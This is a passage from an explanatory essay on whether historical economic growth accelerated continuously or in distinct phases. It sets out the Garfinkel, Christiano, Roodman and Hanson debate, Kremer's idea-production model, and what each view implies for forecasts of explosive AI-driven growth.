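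If he is right, both sides are partly right. Growth did accelerate before 1700, but only mildly. In his equation, the growth rate rises about 2.5-fold between 10,000 BC and 1693, while population rises about 130-fold. That corresponds to an average B of a little under 0.2, well inside Garfinkel's interval. If that early trend had continued, it would not have reached infinity until 3130, and the later surge departed from it.

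The data provide only weak support for this, however. HYDE draws on the same atlas as Kremer and Roodman, and fills the gaps between its estimates by interpolation. Roodman avoided HYDE's population figures because interpolated values look like extra evidence but contain none. The smooth growth that Yakovenko found before 3000 BC may partly reflect this interpolation.

### Parameters and doublings

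Fits with several growth modes are hard to compare with a single curve because they have more adjustable parameters. Hanson's three modes need eight: a starting level and a growth rate for each mode, and a value of *a* for each transition. A hyperbola needs at most three. In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano argued that a model with so many more parameters should fit much better even if it is wrong. When he fitted curves to simulated growth that was continuous but random, two unrelated exponentials joined together often looked like an acceptable fit. He thought the regional radiocarbon curves, which Garfinkel read as showing sudden surges, looked much like these simulations.

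Extra parameters also make any particular version of a model less likely before looking at the data. The version of the three-mode model that fits the data so closely specifies doubling times and dates, so it is a much narrower claim than "growth came in three modes." Christiano suspected that people take the three modes seriously only because of a folk sense that farming and industry were revolutions. He found it inconsistent to rely on that sense while dismissing ancient population figures as guesswork.

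Garfinkel called this a fair point and admitted that the economic historians he relied on also had evidence that was far from great. He was not committed to three clean exponentials. He thought the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth was that growth in each era was irregular but stayed below some rough maximum rate. This is easier to believe than Hanson's curve but harder to test, because it predicts so little about any given century.

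The difference in the number of parameters may be smaller than it looks. Roodman's model has four, and one commenter in a later discussion sketched a phase model with five. In that model, the length of each new phase and its speed relative to the last are drawn at random from fixed distributions. Nobody in the exchange had fitted it, so it is unknown how the two models would compare. Roodman had a different objection to episodic models, which was that he had seen no simple equation in which the present state of the economy determines when the next burst comes. Taken literally, Hanson's curves imply that industry already existed two million years ago and was growing, but was too small to notice.

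Christiano also disagreed with Garfinkel about which parts of the record matter most. If growth tends to speed up once every few doublings of output, periods should be weighted by the number of doublings they contain rather than their length in years. In Roodman's series, output doubled about 7.4 times in the 11,500 years between 10,000 BC and 1500, and about 8.1 times in the five centuries since. On this view the two periods are about equally important, and so is all the time before 10,000 BC. Christiano estimated that changes within the period from 10,000 BC to 1500 provide perhaps a third of the evidence for choosing between continuous acceleration and three exponentials. A thousand years of steady growth in antiquity is then weak evidence against acceleration, since the economy might not have doubled even once in that time.

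Someone who expects accelerations to arrive at random times, regardless of how fast the economy is growing, would weight each century equally, and the ancient record would then dominate. The choice of weights depends on what one already believes about the causes of growth, so the data can't determine it.

Christiano thought the centuries after 1500 clearly supported his view, because growth kept accelerating in the one period with decent data, and three exponentials fit that period very badly. Garfinkel answered that growth could follow almost any path during a phase change lasting a few hundred years, especially as new methods spread unevenly around the world. He added that the data are worse than they look, since even in the 1970s estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Early in the period, maize and potatoes also arrived from the Americas, an unusual event that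 may have caused much of the rise in population.

Counting in doublings also gives more weight to the recent slowdown. Output has doubled about three times since 1960, without the acceleration that a hyperbolic curve predicts. By Christiano's measure, those six decades count for as much as several thousand years of antiquity. He acknowledged that the slowdown is among the main evidence against continuous acceleration and should raise the probability of stagnation.

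## What caused faster growth, and what that implies for AI forecasts

The growth record can't show whether growth accelerated continuously or changed around the Industrial Revolution, so the choice between these accounts depends largely on which explains the record better. Kremer explains continuous acceleration by arguing that more people have more ideas. But even if they do, growth need not accelerate, because new ideas may get harder to find.

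### When more people don't bring faster growth

In Kremer's basic model, a given population improves technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. A more general version has two adjustable exponents:

dA/dt = a × p^λ × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its improvement per year, p is population and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra people add to invention. It is 1 if twice as many people invent twice as much, and lower if they often duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects further progress. Kremer's basic model has φ = 1. If φ is 0, a fixed population adds the same amount of technology each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If φ is negative, the yearly amount shrinks too.

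Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, a × p^λ × A^(φ−1). In a Malthusian economy, A = c × p^(1−α), where c is subsistence income and α is labor's exponent in production. Substituting this for A leaves a growth rate that depends only on population, raised to the power

B = λ − (1 − φ)(1 − α)

Population and total output grow in fixed proportion to technology, so the same B applies to them. More inventors raise B through λ, while the difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it. The difficulty matters more where land matters more, since each increase in population then requires a larger improvement in technology. With λ = 1, the formula gives:

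| φ | B if land's share is one-third (α = 2/3) | B if land's share is one-quarter (α = 3/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2.1 | −0.03 | 0.23 |

The last row uses an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on 80 years of US data. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, cites it as evidence of steeply diminishing returns to research. If φ was also −2.1 in antiquity and land's share was one-third, the acceleration disappears. Garfinkel made this kind of objection, reporting that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data, though he added that the result depends on the estimation method.

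The objection is weaker than it looks because −2.1 is only just below the threshold of −2. Kremer called one-third a generous figure for land's share, and if the share is one-quarter, B is positive again. It is also unclear whether an estimate from modern research applies well to farmers improving their seeds.

Garfinkel made another argument against the theory, though he admitted it was unfair. If φ is even slightly below 1, the theory implies that hunter-gatherers on a larger Earth, with today's population but the technology of 10,000 BC, would soon innovate faster than we do.

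Kremer had some direct evidence that population size matters. He compared Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. The probability of this happening by chance is one in 120. Davidson noted that Eurasia may instead have led because it started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Even at face value, the comparison supports a positive λ but doesn't determine B. If φ were −2 and land's share were one-third, a larger region would still advance faster than a smaller one, but at a steady rate.

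### The case for a phase change

In an addendum to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel explained why he leaned toward a phase-change explanation. As far as he knew, most prominent economic historians did too, though he said he was not widely read in the field. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change* that, despite many important inventions, technology was not a major factor in growth before the Industrial Revolution, and that institutions and better markets mattered more. What Garfinkel had read about China between AD 200 and 1800 fitted this view, since much of the growth came from new crops, land reclamation and wider trade.

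Roodman replied that economists usually count all of this as technology. In Kremer's model, A covers anything, including institutions and culture, that raises the output a society gets from given inputs. A larger population might also improve institutions and culture faster, because more societies try out different arrangements that others can copy. Garfinkel doubted that institutions accumulate the way ideas do. Roodman's definition also makes the theory hard to test against the history of invention, because almost any cause of growth could count as technology.

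The location of the Industrial Revolution is another difficulty for Kremer's explanation. Most of the key inventions came from Britain. China had roughly 30 times as many people and was similarly advanced, yet historians usually think it made negligible technological progress in the same period. The economic historian Robert Allen attributes the difference to prices. Growing trade had made English wages unusually high and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced labor with coal were profitable in England when they would not have been elsewhere. Using these machines raised productivity and wages, which made further machines worth inventing.

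Christiano was not convinced that China was far behind. Its population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, and in a model like Roodman's, random variation can easily shift a takeoff by 500 years. Garfinkel answered that maize and potatoes, which grow on poor land, explain much of the population surge. According to one set of estimates, industry's share of the Chinese economy halved between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that the surge looked like a blip, but still thought China might well have been innovating rapidly again within 500 or 1,000 years. On that timescale, Britain's lead is compatible with Kremer's theory. But a theory that allows for errors of several centuries can't explain why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did, which is what historians want to know.

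Garfinkel also pointed to large differences in growth between modern countries. For much of its history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, a difference that has little to do with size. Bad institutions can evidently hold growth down for decades, and growth can surge once they change. He thought similar barriers might have affected every country before the Industrial Revolution.

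One such barrier was energy. Before fossil fuels, nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store their power or move it far. Christiano objected that growth sped up before coal could have made much difference, and that it sped up in many industries that did not depend on coal. Garfinkel agreed that coal mattered little until the 19th century. He thought earlier growth from trade brought England to a tipping point where it could make use of coal, and that only then did growth become self-sustaining. Christiano thought this conceded the main point, because he wanted to forecast a large acceleration of the kind that came before the tipping point.

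Garfinkel had listed seven differences between farming and industrial societies, including education, finance, transport and organized research. Christiano argued that a longer list makes a sudden change less plausible. If seven separate factors drive growth and each changes at its own time, total growth should rise gradually. A phase change requires them to change together, which needs an explanation. Garfinkel replied that we can observe that the changes happened within the same few centuries without knowing why, and that historians describe many of them as causing one another. Both replies seem right, but the second depends on histories that Garfinkel himself found less than satisfying. Christiano accepted a sharper break for farming, where the food people grow eventually exceeds the food they find.

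Christiano also suggested how steady growth could look like a sudden change. If a small group or industry grows much faster than the rest of the world, total output hardly changes until that group or industry is large. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, similarly argued that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming.

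Economists have formalized the idea of a phase change. Roodman lists more than a dozen papers that model the great economic transitions, most of which include two ways of producing things. In one well-known version, people farm at first, and scarce land limits how much each extra worker can add to output. Technology improves slowly until industry, which needs little land, becomes profitable. Workers then move into industry and growth jumps. Garfinkel did not endorse any particular model of this kind, but these models show that a phase change can follow from ordinary economic assumptions. They only partly resolve Roodman's complaint that sums of exponentials lack a theory, because they explain one transition and not a series.

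Some models combine the two accounts. In one by the economist Charles Jones, a growing population produces more ideas throughout history, and the share of people doing research also rises around the Industrial Revolution. Davidson, who discussed Garfinkel's view, took a similar position. He thought Kremer's feedback between people and ideas probably played an important role, alongside important structural changes, but he had not had much time to investigate how much each mattered.

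### Forecasts from past accelerations

Garfinkel saw less reason to expect an explosion in growth, but he still considered one quite possible. He thought that if growth has jumped twice in human history, the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%, though lower than a hyperbolic curve would imply.

That estimate doesn't include a date, and the date depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years imply a chance of under 2% per century. But output in Roodman's series has doubled only about 15 times since 10,000 BC, and two jumps in 15 doublings imply a chance of about 13% per doubling. At the recent pace of about five doublings per century, the chance of another jump by the early 22nd century is roughly one-half. Christiano prefers to count in doublings, so he finds the two past jumps much more worrying.

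In Hanson's fit, each new growth mode was between 140 and 250 times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the economy's doubling time to between 9 and 16 days, which is consistent with his own projection of roughly two weeks or less. He thought this new mode could begin within the next century. Roodman observed that if the pattern continued, another mode might follow within days, so a series of exponential modes can also end in a singularity.

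This projection is weak because it extrapolates from two ratios. Davidson thought such breaks might follow no pattern, and that nobody could detect one from so few examples. He still argued that a phase change does not justify ruling out explosive growth, in which world output grows by more than 30% a year. Ruling it out would require explaining why growth has jumped in the past but can't jump again.

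Roodman's forecast depends entirely on the historical curve, so Garfinkel's critique applies to it most directly. But better ancient data would hardly move the projected date. When Davidson refitted Roodman's model without the data before 1300, it still gave more than a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100, though it no longer did when he left out everything before 1600. The forecast therefore depends heavily on treating the early modern speed-up as part of a trend that will continue. Garfinkel doubted this because, although a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits when something's growth rate has recently risen a lot, he expected the explanation to be a one-off change more often.

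The forecast also depends on how the model treats current growth. In Roodman's version, the median first year of explosive growth is 2043. Davidson built a variant that starts from today's actual growth rate, which moved the median to 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870.

Roodman uses the curve mainly to warn about extreme outcomes. In his model, the expected value of future output is infinite, so giving the model even a tiny weight alongside a conventional forecast makes the combined expected value infinite too. This is a good reason to keep extreme outcomes in mind, but a poor way to judge how likely they are, because the result is the same whether the weight is 50% or one in a million. Doubt about ancient population, however great, doesn't change that result.

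Christiano said that historical extrapolation only ever brought him to "maybe, maybe not" on whether a takeoff was approaching. He values the long record because it undermines the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. To judge whether a takeoff was near, he still had to look at what is happening in technology, and Garfinkel's document did not change this.

### Forecasts from models of automation

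Karnofsky reached a similar position in *A note on historical economic growth*, another post on Cold Takes. He still thought accelerating growth was a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit to the past data. If better data showed distinct growth modes instead, he expected his conclusions would "still look about right", with somewhat weaker arguments. He relied mainly on economic theory, since most growth models predict explosive growth if machines take over both research and the production of goods.

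Davidson's report argues, much as Alexander does in *1960*, that AI systems able to replace human workers would restore the loop between output, people and ideas. That loop broke after about 1880, when richer families began having fewer children. The argument borrows Kremer's mechanism, so doubts about whether that mechanism drove ancient growth weaken the argument somewhat.

Steeply diminishing returns to research might seem to block this new loop too. The condition for B to be above 0 can be rewritten as

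λ / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

In the ancient economy, with λ = 1, α = 2/3 and φ = −2, both sides of the condition for accelerating growth equal 3, so growth does not accelerate. For an automated economy, Davidson considers a case equivalent to setting λ and α to 0.9 and keeping φ at −2. The left side is then 9 and the right side is 3, so growth accelerates. Land and other fixed resources limited farmers far more than they would limit this automated economy. One can therefore doubt that ancient growth was hyperbolic and still expect AI to speed up growth.

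Other models in the report need no feedback from ideas at all. If machines can do all the work, output is simply their productivity A times their number K. When people invest a share s of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, the number of machines grows at the rate

s × A − δ

If a quarter of output is invested and 5% of machines wear out each year, growth reaches 30% a year when a dollar's worth of machines produces $1.40 of output a year. Whether AI and robots could become that productive is a question about technology, and data on world population in AD 1 don't help answer it.

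The strongest objections to these models concern tasks that resist automation. If some essential task still needs people, it eventually limits growth, however cheap everything else becomes. Davidson replied that growth could surge for a long time before reaching that limit. In his report's conclusion, he put the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. He based this on a chance above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance above one-third that it then causes explosive growth. Elsewhere in the report, he gave a probability of about 30%. He also kept a separate argument from ignorance, which requires only that growth has accelerated before for reasons nobody fully understands. Garfinkel's critique does not weaken this argument and may strengthen it.

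Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses a model of automation called GATE. The model links investment in AI to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to output (Potlogea and Ho 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). With the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to be able to do about 50 to 70% of them. When Potlogea and Ho added frictions such as uncertain returns and workers who can't switch tasks, growth was still 12% with 40% of tasks automated.

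The calculations do not use premodern growth data, so Garfinkel's critique has little bearing on them. However, the default version predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely, and it puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, far above what anyone was spending. Potlogea and Ho concluded that near-certainty in either direction is unreasonable.

Forecasts of how AI will affect growth over the next decade differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios. In one, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds only about 0.12% a year to growth. Another is based on the views of the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. That scenario assumes growth stays on a trend of 2.07% a year until the end of 2026.

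The philosopher Toby Ord questions whether accelerating growth has to lead to a singularity. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies the feedback that arises when AI helps build better AI, and mentions Kremer's work only as background. Ord shows that the singularity comes from the usual choice of equation, in which the growth rate depends on a power of size. If the growth rate instead rises with the logarithm of size, each doubling of size raises it by the same amount. Growth then speeds up forever and overtakes every exponential, but never becomes infinite.

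Ord also argues that a singularity requires the cycle time of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly toward zero. Kremer's loop depended on births, and a child takes more than a decade to become a worker or an inventor. An AI feedback loop could be much faster, but Ord expects its cycle time to stop shrinking eventually, which would probably end the period of faster-than-exponential progress.
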